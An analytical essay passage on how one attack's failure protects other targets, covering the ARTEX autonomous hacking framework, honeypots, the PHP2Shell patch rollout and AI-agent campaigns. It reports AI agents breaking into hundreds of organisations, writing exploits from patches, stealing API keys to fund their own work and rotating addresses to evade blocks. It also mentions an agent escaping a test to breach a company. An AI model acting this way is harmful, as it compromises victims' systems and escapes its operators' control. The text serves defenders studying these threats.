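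Separate scans also suggest real growth. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that the security company Check Point had found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX by early November, 1,608 of them still publicly accessible. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that another scanning company, Censys, counted 1,465 exposed machines at about the same time. All three figures are well above the 831 consoles that the December count found for the entire period before the removal. The totals still disagree, because the December count has 900 to 1,300 new consoles appearing each week after the removal, which implies at least 4,400 by early November, far more than Check Point found.

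Part of the difference may come from the researchers counting internet addresses, so that a console that moved to a new server was counted twice. An operator who moved every eight days would have accounted for about six of the 7,596 addresses. One person can also run many consoles at once. In the Censys data, about 650 of the 1,465 machines were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, and those 650 may have had very few owners.

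Many owners of the 7,596 consoles were security researchers and companies that run ARTEX to test defences. One is WorkOS, a software company that adopted the tool after a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped from a test and broke into one of the company's systems. The count is therefore good evidence that the software kept spreading, but it doesn't show how many more criminals were using it.

The counts also don't show that the removal made matters worse. Use was already growing fast before it, from fewer than ten new consoles a week in August to an average of about 150 a week from the start of September until the removal. The removal also came a day after CrowdStrike's report, and the publicity alone could have attracted thousands of curious users. New software can spread even faster without a takedown. Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026)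 reports that exposed control panels for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, went from two to 85,478 in about three months. ARTEX might have spread faster than it did if its developer had left the code online. The removal failed to stop the tool, but we can't tell from these counts whether it slowed the tool's spread.

ARTEX also shows that tools, the pyramid's fifth level, can be easy to replace. Tools rank near the top because an attacker who has spent months building or learning one will not want to start again. But the operators of ARTEX didn't build it, and using it mostly means giving it a target and a goal. If ARTEX had vanished, they could have switched to PentAGI, HexStrike AI or another free program of the same kind.

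Defenders can still find attackers' servers when many attackers share the same tool. For Cobalt Strike, Paine describes how they send a suspicious server certain requests, recognise the tool from the replies, download its settings and extract the addresses it uses. The resulting lists need constant refreshing, but they disrupt attacks in the experience of Paine and colleagues, who have used them to protect public bodies. Defenders can search for ARTEX consoles in a similar way, using the tool's icon, and can find one before its operator has attacked anyone.

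A list of consoles has a limited effect, though, because the agents can attack from other addresses and can replace blocked ones within minutes. The Hacker News recommends watching for behaviour that persists across forks, such as sign-in attempts spaced exactly one second apart. An operator could presumably randomise that interval with a small code change, so even behaviour at the top of the pyramid may be easy to change when it is built into the software.

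## Software flaws and defences that many targets share

An attacker who loses an address or a domain can get another within minutes, but a software flaw is harder to replace. Once the software's maker fixes the flaw, the exploit fails against every customer who installs the fix, including those who have never heard of the attack. The attacker then has to find or buy another flaw.

This is the strongest form of spillover, because one discovery changes a product that millions of targets may use. Security companies can get a similar effect without fixing any software. If an antivirus company identifies a malicious file on one customer's computer, it can add the file's hash to a list that every copy of its program downloads, and those copies then block the same file on other customers' computers.

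### From a decoy to a fix

A software maker can usually fix a flaw that attackers already use only after someone catches the exploit and works out which flaw it relies on. Techzine's *Citrix and Cisco attacks discovered via Amazon honeypot* describes a 2025 case involving MadPot, Amazon's worldwide network of decoys, whose tens of thousands of sensors record more than 100 million connection attempts a day. MadPot recorded attempts to exploit a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, which many companies use for remote access, before the flaw was public. When Amazon investigated the same attacker further, it found an exploit for an undocumented flaw in Cisco's Identity Service Engine, which controls who may connect to a company's network. This exploit gave the attacker administrator access without a login.

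Attempts against worthless decoys thus helped expose two exploits that worked against real companies. Citrix released patches at the end of June, and Cisco warned its customers on 17 July. On 28 July a researcher published technical details of the Cisco flaw and a way to exploit it. Customers who had installed the fix by then were safe from both the original attacker and anyone who copied the published method, but the rest now faced more attackers.

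The attacker seems to have struck indiscriminately, which is unusual for a group with such valuable exploits and probably explains why it hit decoys. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) showed how long exploits could last in an earlier period. They searched records of files on 11 million computers for malware that had used a flaw before its disclosure, and found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously known to be zero-days. The 312-day average that Axelrod and Iliev cite comes from their study.

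### One block in every browser

Centrally delivered blocks are easier to study with phishing pages, because there are so many such pages. All major browsers check the pages people visit against a detection service, such as Google Safe Browsing. Once the service identifies a page as malicious, every browser that relies on it can show a warning. One person's report can therefore protect people with no connection to that person, including those who pay nothing for security.

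To measure how quickly this happens, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, worked with a large financial company that phishers often imitate. Many phishing pages load images from the real company's website, or send victims there afterwards, and both leave a record in the company's logs. Over a year, the logs recorded 4.8 million victims visiting phishing pages. They covered about 39% of the known phishing hostnames that targeted the company. The table gives the study's average timeline of an attack.

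| Time relative to detection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 h 42 min before | First visit, probably the attacker testing the page |
| 8 h 44 min before | First victim arrives |
| Detection | 63% of victims have already visited |
| 1 hour after | Page is 72% as effective as before detection |
| 2 hours after | 44% as effective |
| 7 hours after | Less than 10% as effective |
| 12 h 26 min after | Last victim arrives |

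The effectiveness figures compare people whose browsers show warnings with all visitors, which separates the effect of the warnings from the natural decline in visits. Once the services had detected a page, the warnings spread quickly and worked well. But 63% of the victims were caught before detection, so detecting pages faster could have saved far more people than delivering warnings faster.

These averages describe the typical attack, but the central block worked worst against the pages that did most of the harm. The largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89% of victims, and some of those pages stayed online for as long as nine months. Many phishing pages show security companies' scanners a harmless page and show the fake login only to real visitors.

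Late detection could still help people who had already given away their passwords. At least 7.4% of the visitors whom the company could identify went on to suffer a fraudulent transaction, on average about five days after the visit. Oest and colleagues used that interval to help secure tens of thousands of accounts.

The data are from 2018 and 2019, and browsers may have become faster since. Galloway and colleagues' newer experiment suggests that coverage is still uneven, but it had no victims, so it couldn't measure how much harm a real campaign would do before it was detected.

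### Whether to use an exploit now or save it

An attacker who expects a fix has to decide which targets are worth an exploit. Axelrod and Iliev's model turns this into a comparison between an exploit's stealth $S$, its chance of surviving use, and its persistence $P$, its chance of surviving a wait. Let $g$ be the gain from using it now and $V$ the value of having a working exploit next period. If the attacker doesn't discount the future, using it is worth $g+SV$ and waiting is worth $PV$. The attacker should use it when

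$$g>(P-S)V.$$

Suppose the attacker can target one firm each month. In nine months out of ten it is an ordinary firm worth 1, and in the tenth it is a turbine maker worth 10. The attacker can use the exploit every month or save it for turbine makers.

| Stealth | Persistence | Value if used every month | Value if saved for turbine makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.9 | 12.7 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
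| 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

With a stealth of 0.85, the attacker does best by attacking everyone, and hits an average of six ordinary firms and 0.67 turbine makers before losing the exploit. If better detection cuts stealth to 0.5, the attacker does better by saving the exploit for turbine makers, and hits an average of 0.71. In this example, better detection protects the ordinary firms completely without anyone having to install a patch, but leaves the turbine makers slightly worse off, because the attacker no longer risks losing the exploit on less valuable targets.

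Lower persistence has the opposite effect. If defenders become better at finding flaws by themselves, an unused exploit is likely to become worthless soon, so the attacker has less reason to wait. With persistence at 0.6, the exploit is worth about half as much as it was to an attacker who could save it, but the attacker goes back to attacking everyone, including ordinary firms.

Both quantities also depend on how quickly customers install fixes. A maker can fix a flaw within a day of its discovery, but the exploit still works on any machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix. Stealth is therefore higher against an organisation that updates slowly than against one that updates the same night.

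### What disclosure teaches other attackers

A software maker has to announce a fix to get customers to install it, and attackers read the same announcement. They can also compare the program before and after the fix to see which code changed, and work out the flaw from that. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks using a flaw increased by as much as 100,000 times after it was disclosed.

If disclosure multiplies the attacks on each unpatched machine by $M$, and a share $u$ of machines stays unpatched, the total number of attacks on vulnerable machines changes by a factor of $uM$. For example, if $M$ is 1,000 and half the machines stay unpatched, the total rises to 500 times its previous level. With the same $M$, the total falls only if owners patch more than 99.9% of machines.

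This overstates the harm, because a second attack with the same exploit often fails for the same reason as the first. Keeping quiet would also leave every customer exposed to anyone who already had the exploit. Disclosure gives customers a way to protect themselves, but it increases the risk to those who don't or can't use it.

Many owners are slow to fix known flaws. Verizon's 2025 breach report found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of a group of flaws in internet-facing devices, and took a median of 32 days to do so. Attackers were using the Citrix and Cisco exploits before any public warning.

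### The PHP2Shell flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let anyone on the internet run code on a web server without logging in. According to PHP's *News Archive* (2026), one flaw occurs when PHP runs out of memory while preparing a request, and may then treat half-prepared data as valid when it cleans up. The other can make PHP keep using a record of an old request after releasing the memory that held it.

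The flaws go back more than a decade. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), a PHP developer noticed signs of the memory problem in 2024 while fixing faults found by an audit. Nobody could show how to attack it, every proposed repair had drawbacks, and the work stalled. On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause on the same day. Another company, Wiz, reported a different route of attack 13 days later.

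An attacker who had known of the memory flaw for years would have had an exploit with very high persistence, in Axelrod and Iliev's terms, until that summer. Researchers used AI models in the search for the flaw, and Wiz's team, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said that building the exploit had been close to the limit of what people could do unaided. If two teams can now report the same old flaw on the same day, keeping an exploit in reserve has become riskier.

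PHP's developers planned to release the fix at 14:00 UTC on 22 October, after giving it privately to the companies that package PHP for their own users. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) describes how the plan failed. At about 15:00 on 20 October, the flaws' identification numbers began to spread on forums and social media, along with wrong details. The developers brought the release forward by a day. About half an hour after that announcement, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. At 07:41 on 21 October, the software company Chainguard released fixed versions more than six hours before the new release time, which gave attackers a chance to study the fix before most users could install it.

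None of this seems to have been malicious. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that the consultant who posted the numbers on the forum Hacker News apologised and said a contact had told them there was no embargo. Chainguard's chief executive defended the early release, saying that the company had consulted other researchers and made the fix available to everyone. But the leaks show that a product this common is difficult to patch, because the developers had to tell many companies in advance so that users could update at once, and any of those companies could leak the information.

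Many organisations took their websites offline instead of waiting. The UK's cybersecurity agency advised anyone who could not patch to do so. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* lists the Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia among those that went offline. Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the site that carried its advice on the flaws.

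Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that one of Amazon's decoys had already recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October. Amazon confirmed this publicly only after the patches were out. PHP's developers had said that they might release the fix early if they saw evidence of attacks, so a prompt report of the attempt could have let every PHP user patch sooner. The schedule changed because of the forum post instead.

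Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release. It counted tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions. Researchers testing the flaws may have made some of these attempts, and the counts don't measure how many could have worked.

### Who installed the fix

Patching was much slower. The scanning company Censys looked for PHP services that reveal their version number. After nearly a week, 11.2 million of them (about 26%) ran a fixed version and 32.5 million did not, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). By early November the fixed share was about 37%, based on the Censys figures in @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026). On 19 November more than half of the affected servers were still unpatched, according to Cybernews' *PHP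 won’t let admins catch a break* (2026).

Owners of recent PHP versions updated fastest. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reports that after about five days, nearly 75% of services on PHP 8.5 and 64% on 8.4 had the update, but just under half of those on 8.3 and 8.2 did. Some 24 million services ran version 8.1 or older, for which the developers no longer make regular releases. The developers published source code fixes for three old versions, but someone has to build a working program from that code before the fixes can be used.

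The true number of vulnerable services may be lower, because some suppliers fix old versions without changing the version number, and Censys counts those as vulnerable. It could also be higher, because about 58 million services hide their version. Either way, the spillover from a patch goes mainly to owners who keep their software current and probably have better defences anyway. An attacker who will accept any website still has millions to choose from, but the exploit may stop working against a particular well-run company on the first night.

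Fixing a flaw also doesn't undo earlier thefts. One way of exploiting PHP2Shell copies part of the server's memory, which may contain other users' passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* points out that those passwords still work after the patch unless someone changes them.

### Why few break-ins followed

Despite millions of attempts on tens of millions of vulnerable servers, there were few known break-ins. On 26 October, SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks only on decoys. A researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 successes on servers set up to make the attack easy. The security company Palo Alto Networks linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how the attackers got in.

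Confirmed break-ins followed, mostly on a small group of devices. The security firm Dream found 25 compromised firewalls and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The attackers had combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take full control. According to figures from the security company Kaspersky, reported by @IT, they had found about 19,000 devices and chosen 240 to attack.

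Kaspersky attributes the lack of mass break-ins to differences between copies of PHP. The attack depends on how PHP was built, how much memory it may use and which application runs on it, so one exploit can't work everywhere. Modern systems also place a program's code and data at random positions in memory each time it starts. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security, quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), thinks this is part of the reason there haven't been mass break-ins, since most of the published exploits could not reliably get past it.

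Random placement makes each copy of a program slightly different, but one maker can still fix them all. An attacker can guess again after a failure, but wrong guesses often crash the program, and Kaspersky lists server errors after memory failures among the signs of an attack. This protection may not last. The security company Trail of Bits has an unreleased exploit that, according to its chief executive, works on ordinary PHP servers with random placement switched on.

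### When a shared defence fails

Cloudflare gave its customers' websites some protection before their owners did anything, by adding rules that blocked known forms of the attack for all customers, including those on free plans. Attackers then varied their requests to get around the rules, as IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* reports, and Cloudflare kept updating the rules. While a new variation got past them, it could have worked against every unpatched customer that relied on the same rules.

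The devices in Dream's report were themselves defences. Palo Alto Networks' firewalls use PHP for their administration pages, and attackers could reach those pages where owners had left them open to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that attackers also used PHP2Shell against Check Point's security gateways from 30 October. A company could have counted an unpatched firewall and the unpatched website behind it as two layers, but they were exposed to a common-cause failure because the same flaw affected both.

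*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Bace and colleagues, 2003) made the classic case against depending on widely shared software. Most computers then ran Microsoft's operating system, so a worm that could infect one of them could infect nearly all. The paper compared this to a field planted with a single crop, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the machines in a government or a critical industry.

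Using different software at different targets has a drawback, and how much it matters depends on what defenders most want to avoid. Suppose 500 firms share one mail filter, which has a 1% chance of failing at all of them together. If half the firms switch to an unrelated filter with the same chance of failing, the chance of losing all 500 falls to 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least 250 rises to about 2%. With ten such filters, each used by 50 firms, the chance of losing at least 50 firms is nearly 10%. The average loss is five firms in every case. Diversity therefore makes catastrophes rarer but small losses more frequent, which helps an attacker who needs only one success anywhere.

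Using many different products also reduces the benefits of sharing one. If ten makers sell ten products, someone has to find and fix ten sets of flaws, and an attack on one product's customers teaches the other nine makers little. A small maker may also have nobody like Calif or OpenAI looking for its mistakes. Geer and colleagues' argument is strongest for worms, which can reach everyone before a fix exists, and weaker for slow campaigns, where a single maker has time to protect all its customers after one discovery.

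In their work on cyber-insurance, Bohme and Kataria distinguish correlated failures among the machines within one firm from correlated failures across firms. An insurer can manage the first kind by charging that firm more, but the second threatens the insurer itself. Suppose an insurer covers 500 firms, each with a 1% chance of a claim each year, and has enough money for 15 claims. If the claims are independent, the insurer would run short in fewer than one year in 10,000. If all 500 firms depend on one product that fails everywhere or nowhere, it would run short in one year in 100 on average, and would need enough money for 500 claims to be safe.

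Premiums have to cover the cost of holding that extra money, even though the average number of claims is the same. An individual firm has little reason to consider this when it chooses software. It benefits from a popular product's quick fixes and the many people looking for flaws, while the added risk of everyone failing together falls mostly on others.

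## Whether AI agents make attempts independent again

An attacker who loses a domain or an exploit has to replace it, and also has to study each new target. One failed attack protects other targets in large part because this work takes time. AI agents can now do much of it by themselves, which could make attempts on different targets nearly independent again.

In the earlier illustration, an attacker has a 1% chance of success against the first target, and that chance shrinks by a twentieth with each failure. Over 500 targets, the attacker has an 18% chance of at least one success. The table shows how that 18% changes when an agent gives the attacker one new ability and everything else stays the same. The sizes of the changes are invented.

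| What the agent does | What changes | Chance of any success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | – | 18% |
| Tries a second method after a block | Chance per attempt rises from 1% to 2% | 33% |
| Writes different code for each target | Spillover falls from 5% to 1% | 63% |
| Replaces burned infrastructure | Floor rises from zero to 0.5% | 92% |
| Attacks every target before the first warning | Lag rises from zero to 500 attempts | 99.3% |

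The 33% figure overstates the attacker's chances, because a second method also leaves a second set of traces. If the second method doubles both the chance of success and the spillover, the ratio $p/r$ stays the same and the attacker is back at 18%. Changing method after a block therefore helps across a whole campaign only if it increases the chance of success proportionally more than the spillover.

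### A credential theft campaign in under six hours

Google's third-quarter report on attackers' use of AI, *From Prompting to Autonomy* (8 September 2026), describes a campaign that combined several of these abilities. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud account and set up a team of agents there. The attacker used a coding chatbot and written instructions to plan, build and run the campaign in less than six hours. It stole thousands of login credentials from other organisations.

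The agents scanned for flaws, fixed their own errors and switched internet addresses without human help. Automatic switching lets even attackers with little skill evade address blocks. Working from the victim's cloud account made blocking harder still, much as residential proxies do, because the traffic came from a legitimate organisation's addresses.

The fastest warnings in Galloway and colleagues' experiment would have arrived during those six hours, but the slower ones, which took a day or more, would have arrived after the campaign ended. Thousands of credentials were stolen, but without the number of failed attempts, we can't tell how likely each attempt was to succeed, or whether that chance fell as the hours passed.

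John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to choose attacks that are "faster than we can respond to", according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). Google said in the same article that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. Diario TI's *Google detecta agentes de IA capaces de automatizar el robo masivo* (2026) interprets these pipelines as systems that both discover and exploit zero-days.

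By November Google had found an attacker's system that needed no human to turn a software maker's patch into an attack. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes the system, called exploit_agent. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw that was fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. Google found it on an exposed server that also held data stolen from victims.

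Such a system gives owners less time to install a fix, but it doesn't make attempts independent, because every attempt with the same exploit depends on the same flaw and fails wherever the owner has patched it. The same is true of an August campaign described in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, in which attackers used language models to list targets and attack hundreds of organisations, all through PaperCut, a print management product.

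Producing many different exploits doesn't help either if none of them works. After PHP's developers fixed the PHP2Shell flaws, hundreds of exploits that did nothing appeared online, and Google attributes such surges to language models. An attacker who tried them all would have made hundreds of different attempts with no chance of success. Defenders still had to spend some time checking each exploit.

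### Two hundred organisations in eleven days

The largest documented test of how many targets AI agents can attack began on 17 October, when Vapor Panda, an espionage group linked to China, started using ARTEX. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. A human set the goals and stepped in at decision points. When one route into a target failed, the agents tried another.

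CrowdStrike, which uncovered the campaign, confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. It also told reporters that about 140 targets were compromised. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains that this larger figure includes break-ins the company inferred with moderate confidence.

The estimate of spillover depends heavily on which count is right. In the simple model, the expected number of successes is at most $1/r$, even if the first attempt is certain to succeed. A spillover of 5% would therefore allow about 20 successes on average, far below 140. For 200 attempts to produce 140 successes, the spillover could be no more than about 0.4%, unless the warnings came too late to count. Nine successes would be compatible with a spillover as high as 11%. So if the larger figure is right, failures and discoveries at some targets did very little to protect the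 others, but if only the nine confirmed cases were real, the campaign provides almost no evidence about spillover.

An attack through a supplier gives a similar result with firmer numbers. In October another group, Storm-0940, broke into ConnectWise's cloud backup service and used ARTEX to try to break into the Microsoft 365 environments of more than 2,250 of its customers. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 that were compromised. This again implies that either the spillover was below about 0.6% or the warnings arrived too late. But the attempts all relied on the same break-in, so they were not independent, and closing that route would have protected every customer at once.

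In Vapor Panda's campaign, the agents were much faster inside each target than across targets. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, said a human intruder typed up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports an FBI alert warning that ARTEX generates noisy traffic but leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

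Three hours may well be too short for a victim to defend itself. But 200 targets in 11 days is about 18 a day, and at that pace an attacker starts on two or three others in three hours. If the attempts were spread evenly, a warning sent as soon as the first victim was compromised could have reached nearly all the rest in time. CrowdStrike published its report on 29 October, after the 11 days were over. It may have warned its own customers earlier, but the public heard too late because discovery and reporting took days. An attacker without AI could also have kept up 18 attempts a day.

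### What worms could already do

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, thinks the fear of machine-speed attacks is mostly marketing. His *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, September 2026) points out that the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet within a day in 1988. In 2003, SQL Slammer reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. A new web server with nothing on it would probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated attempts a day, most from programs that contain no AI.

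Hutchins adds that language models are slow by comparison, and that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello". In 2025, intruders took 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine they entered to the next. That time is falling, but it was already falling before ChatGPT came out. Most criminals don't need to build anything with AI, because they can rent malware, spam and stolen access from others.

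Each attempt also costs money, which the coin-tossing argument leaves out. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on an undefended simulated network, the model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. Hutchins puts the price at $2,500 to $12,500 per attempt. At those prices, 500 attempts would cost between $1.25 million and $6.25 million.

Hutchins is right about the sharing lag. Attackers could already strike everywhere before the first warning when there were no AI agents, so striking simultaneously doesn't by itself make AI attacks a new problem. But a worm can't adapt to what it finds at each victim, which Schechter and Smith counted as a limit on parallel theft. Agents weaken that limit because they can attack many targets at once and adapt to each one.

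One of Amazon's decoys recorded such adaptation. It offered tools that no standard attack program could have used. According to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026), an intruder immediately used them correctly and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. It tried five ways to get data out, changing its approach after each failure. Amazon concluded with moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent, since a person would have needed hours to understand the tools and a fixed script could not have called them.

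Later events have weakened Hutchins's claim that AI-automated attacks are extremely rare. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month ended. These numbers are still tiny compared with the usual volume of automated attempts, but the attacks include deep intrusions into governments and companies, which Hutchins says have mostly needed human operators.

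The cost argument has also become weaker. The FBI found that attackers mostly ran ARTEX on Chinese models, with cheap versions of DeepSeek the most common. Other attackers don't pay at all. In several cases that Google's incident responders handled, intruders ran AI models at the expense of the organisation they had broken into. Some victims received fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Defenders can cut off stolen access, though. One botnet made millions of requests to AI models over about 24 hours before it lost the credentials it was using.

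Meyers, whose company sells protection against such attacks, partly agrees with Hutchins. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Meyers says attackers now use existing methods much faster and on a much larger scale, and that organisations can still detect these methods if they monitor their systems around the clock.

### How different the attacks really are

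Writing new code for each target reduces spillover only if defenders were relying on the code to recognise the attack. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes two campaigns in Latin America in which agents wrote scripts as needed. The scripts differed each time, so security products that look for known tools were less likely to catch them. In terms of the pyramid of pain, the agents made file hashes nearly useless to defenders and also avoided some familiar tools.

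Higher up the pyramid, the two campaigns looked so alike that Trend Micro at first suspected they were connected. Both used the same four publicly available hacking tools and the same way of passing commands into a victim's network. The first group worked in Spanish and attacked mainly Mexican government bodies, while the second worked in Portuguese and attacked Brazilian financial firms. Trend Micro now treats them as separate.

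One explanation is that language models trained on similar material suggest similar methods. If so, a defender who learned how one group worked would be better prepared for other groups too. There is little evidence for this. The first group used Anthropic's Claude, but Trend Micro could not identify the second group's model. Human intruders have also long used the tools the two groups shared, so the operators may have asked the models for them.

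Shared software leaves clearer traces. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* reports that Microsoft has named six groups that use ARTEX, some working for states and some for money. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) lists folder names and command options that contain abbreviations of the tool's name, which CrowdStrike advises defenders to search for. A defender who learns these markers from one group's attack can look for them in every other group's. But any operator can rename a folder, and publicity evidently did not deter Vapor Panda, which began using ARTEX ten days after CrowdStrike publicly described attacks with it.

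No one seems to have published a measurement of how varied AI-generated attacks are. The nearest figure comes from Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026), which reports that more than 70% of the exploits against AI software that Amazon's decoys recorded in 2026 were new to Amazon's data. But that figure covers attacks *on* AI systems, whether people or AI wrote them. Nearly half targeted flaws published that same year, so much of the novelty came from new software with new flaws.

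A proper test would have many agents attack copies of the same network, then write a detection rule from one failed attempt and count how many of the others it catches. Researchers would need to repeat this with different models and tools, because an attacker can switch between them. If the rule caught 90% of the other attempts, agents would be little better than an ordinary malware kit at preventing one failure from helping defenders catch other attacks.

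An attacker can succeed with far fewer than 500 different techniques. In the earlier example, where each technique works either on some targets or on none, seven unrelated techniques were enough when each had an even chance of working. If each had only a 10% chance, the attacker would need 22 for a 90% chance that at least one works. A handful of agents could therefore be enough if their techniques differed, but 500 agents that all settle on the same two or three ideas would give far less variety than their number suggests.

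### Attackers who leave hard targets alone

Some attackers who use AI encounter so little spillover that they don't try to escape it. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a person or small group who took over more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The attacker got in through administration pages that the firewalls' owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login step, and exploited no flaw in the firewalls themselves.

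The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools. Amazon judged that the results would once have required a much larger and more skilled team. The AI's plans stopped working when the attacker reached a well-defended network, and the attacker recorded repeated failures in their notes. Amazon found that the attacker then moved on to easier targets instead of persisting.

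When an attacker moves on like this, each failure sets it back little and the next target is no harder than before, which is close to what the coin-tossing argument describes. But AI had little to do with that. Amazon lists two IP addresses for the campaign and saw both in use from its first day to its last. The attacker used one of them for 39 days to scan for targets and break into an average of 15 firewalls a day. An AI agent could have replaced that address in minutes, but the attacker apparently never needed to, so few defenders can have been blocking it.

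Amazon also doubts that lists of indicators would help much against such an attacker, because the attacker used free programs that legitimate security testers also use. It recommends looking for unusual behaviour, such as logins from unexpected places.

Moving to another target works only while weak targets remain. Suppose one firm in a hundred has a guessable password. An attacker who tries 30 turbine makers has a 26% chance of finding at least one. If attempts were independent, a second round over the same 30 would raise that to 45%, but if the attacker tries the same passwords and no firm has changed its own, the second round adds nothing. Working faster doesn't help this attacker, who needs either more turbine makers or a different method.

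A newer campaign suggests that agents can sometimes find the different method themselves. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* reports that Amazon found an attacker had used agents called Cairn to target East Asian universities for about 48 hours from 8 September. In about 11 minutes, the agents found and used a zero-day in MONAI Label, a free program for research on medical images. In a later session, they used it to take full control of the server.

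That matters because the threat of losing an exploit is part of what holds attackers back. If the attacker can always find another at cost $c$, then losing the exploit costs only $c$, which replaces $V$ in Axelrod and Iliev's condition for using it now:

$$g>(P-S)\,c.$$

In the earlier example with a persistence of 0.9 and a stealth of 0.5, the attacker did better to save the exploit for turbine makers. If the attacker could replace the exploit for less than two and a half times the value of an ordinary firm, it would be better to use it on everyone.

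For most products, replacements probably aren't that easy to find yet. MONAI Label is a specialist research tool that few people have probably searched for flaws. The same agents spent about 16 hours on a university database and failed to take control of it. They also tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations on another machine without getting in. Amazon reconstructed the whole operation because the attacker had left the Cairn server open to the internet. Amazon then told MONAI Label's developers, who released a fix for every user.

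### Agents that give their operators away

The records that make an agent effective can also expose its other attempts. Moses, who heads security at Amazon, reports that from 3 October to 5 November the company's decoys captured requests from ARTEX agents. The agents were stealing keys to AI services and using them to pay for more of their own work. Some of the services they found were decoys, and the requests they sent to these decoys contained their operating memory, including notes on their other operations.

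Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* says that these notes named hundreds of targets, some of which the agents had not broken into. Amazon notified customers who might be affected. An ordinary failed attempt gives defenders an address or a file and leaves them to guess who else is in danger, but here a few attempts on worthless machines gave them a list of targets. Operators can presumably stop their agents from sending so much, but agents that build on each other's discoveries have to store those discoveries somewhere.

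Human operators make such mistakes too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike linked a series of AI-assisted attacks on South Korean financial firms through a single address. The server at that address led to another that held the attacker's saved AI sessions, in one of which the attacker had typed a Telegram username and a home city. An agent can replace an exposed server but not an arrested operator, and South Korean police have separately arrested seven people over attacks, most of them carried out with ARTEX, on more than 90 organisations.

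Defenders are also using AI to shorten the lag. Amazon's decoys record nearly two billion interactions each day. Amazon uses models to look for new techniques in this data and automatically turns what they find into detection rules for its customers. Attackers' speed helps defenders because faster attackers also reach decoys sooner. The median time before a new decoy recorded an exploit against AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026.

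Defenders occasionally discover an exploit before the campaign starts. In May 2026 Google reported finding one that an attacker had planned to use widely, and said the discovery may have prevented the attack. An attacker with a single exploit can lose a whole campaign this way, while an attacker whose agents can write a different exploit for each product would lose only part of it. Amazon's automatic rules are limited for the same reason. A rule written from one agent's attack protects other customers only if the next agent's attack is similar.

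## What AI companies can see and pass on

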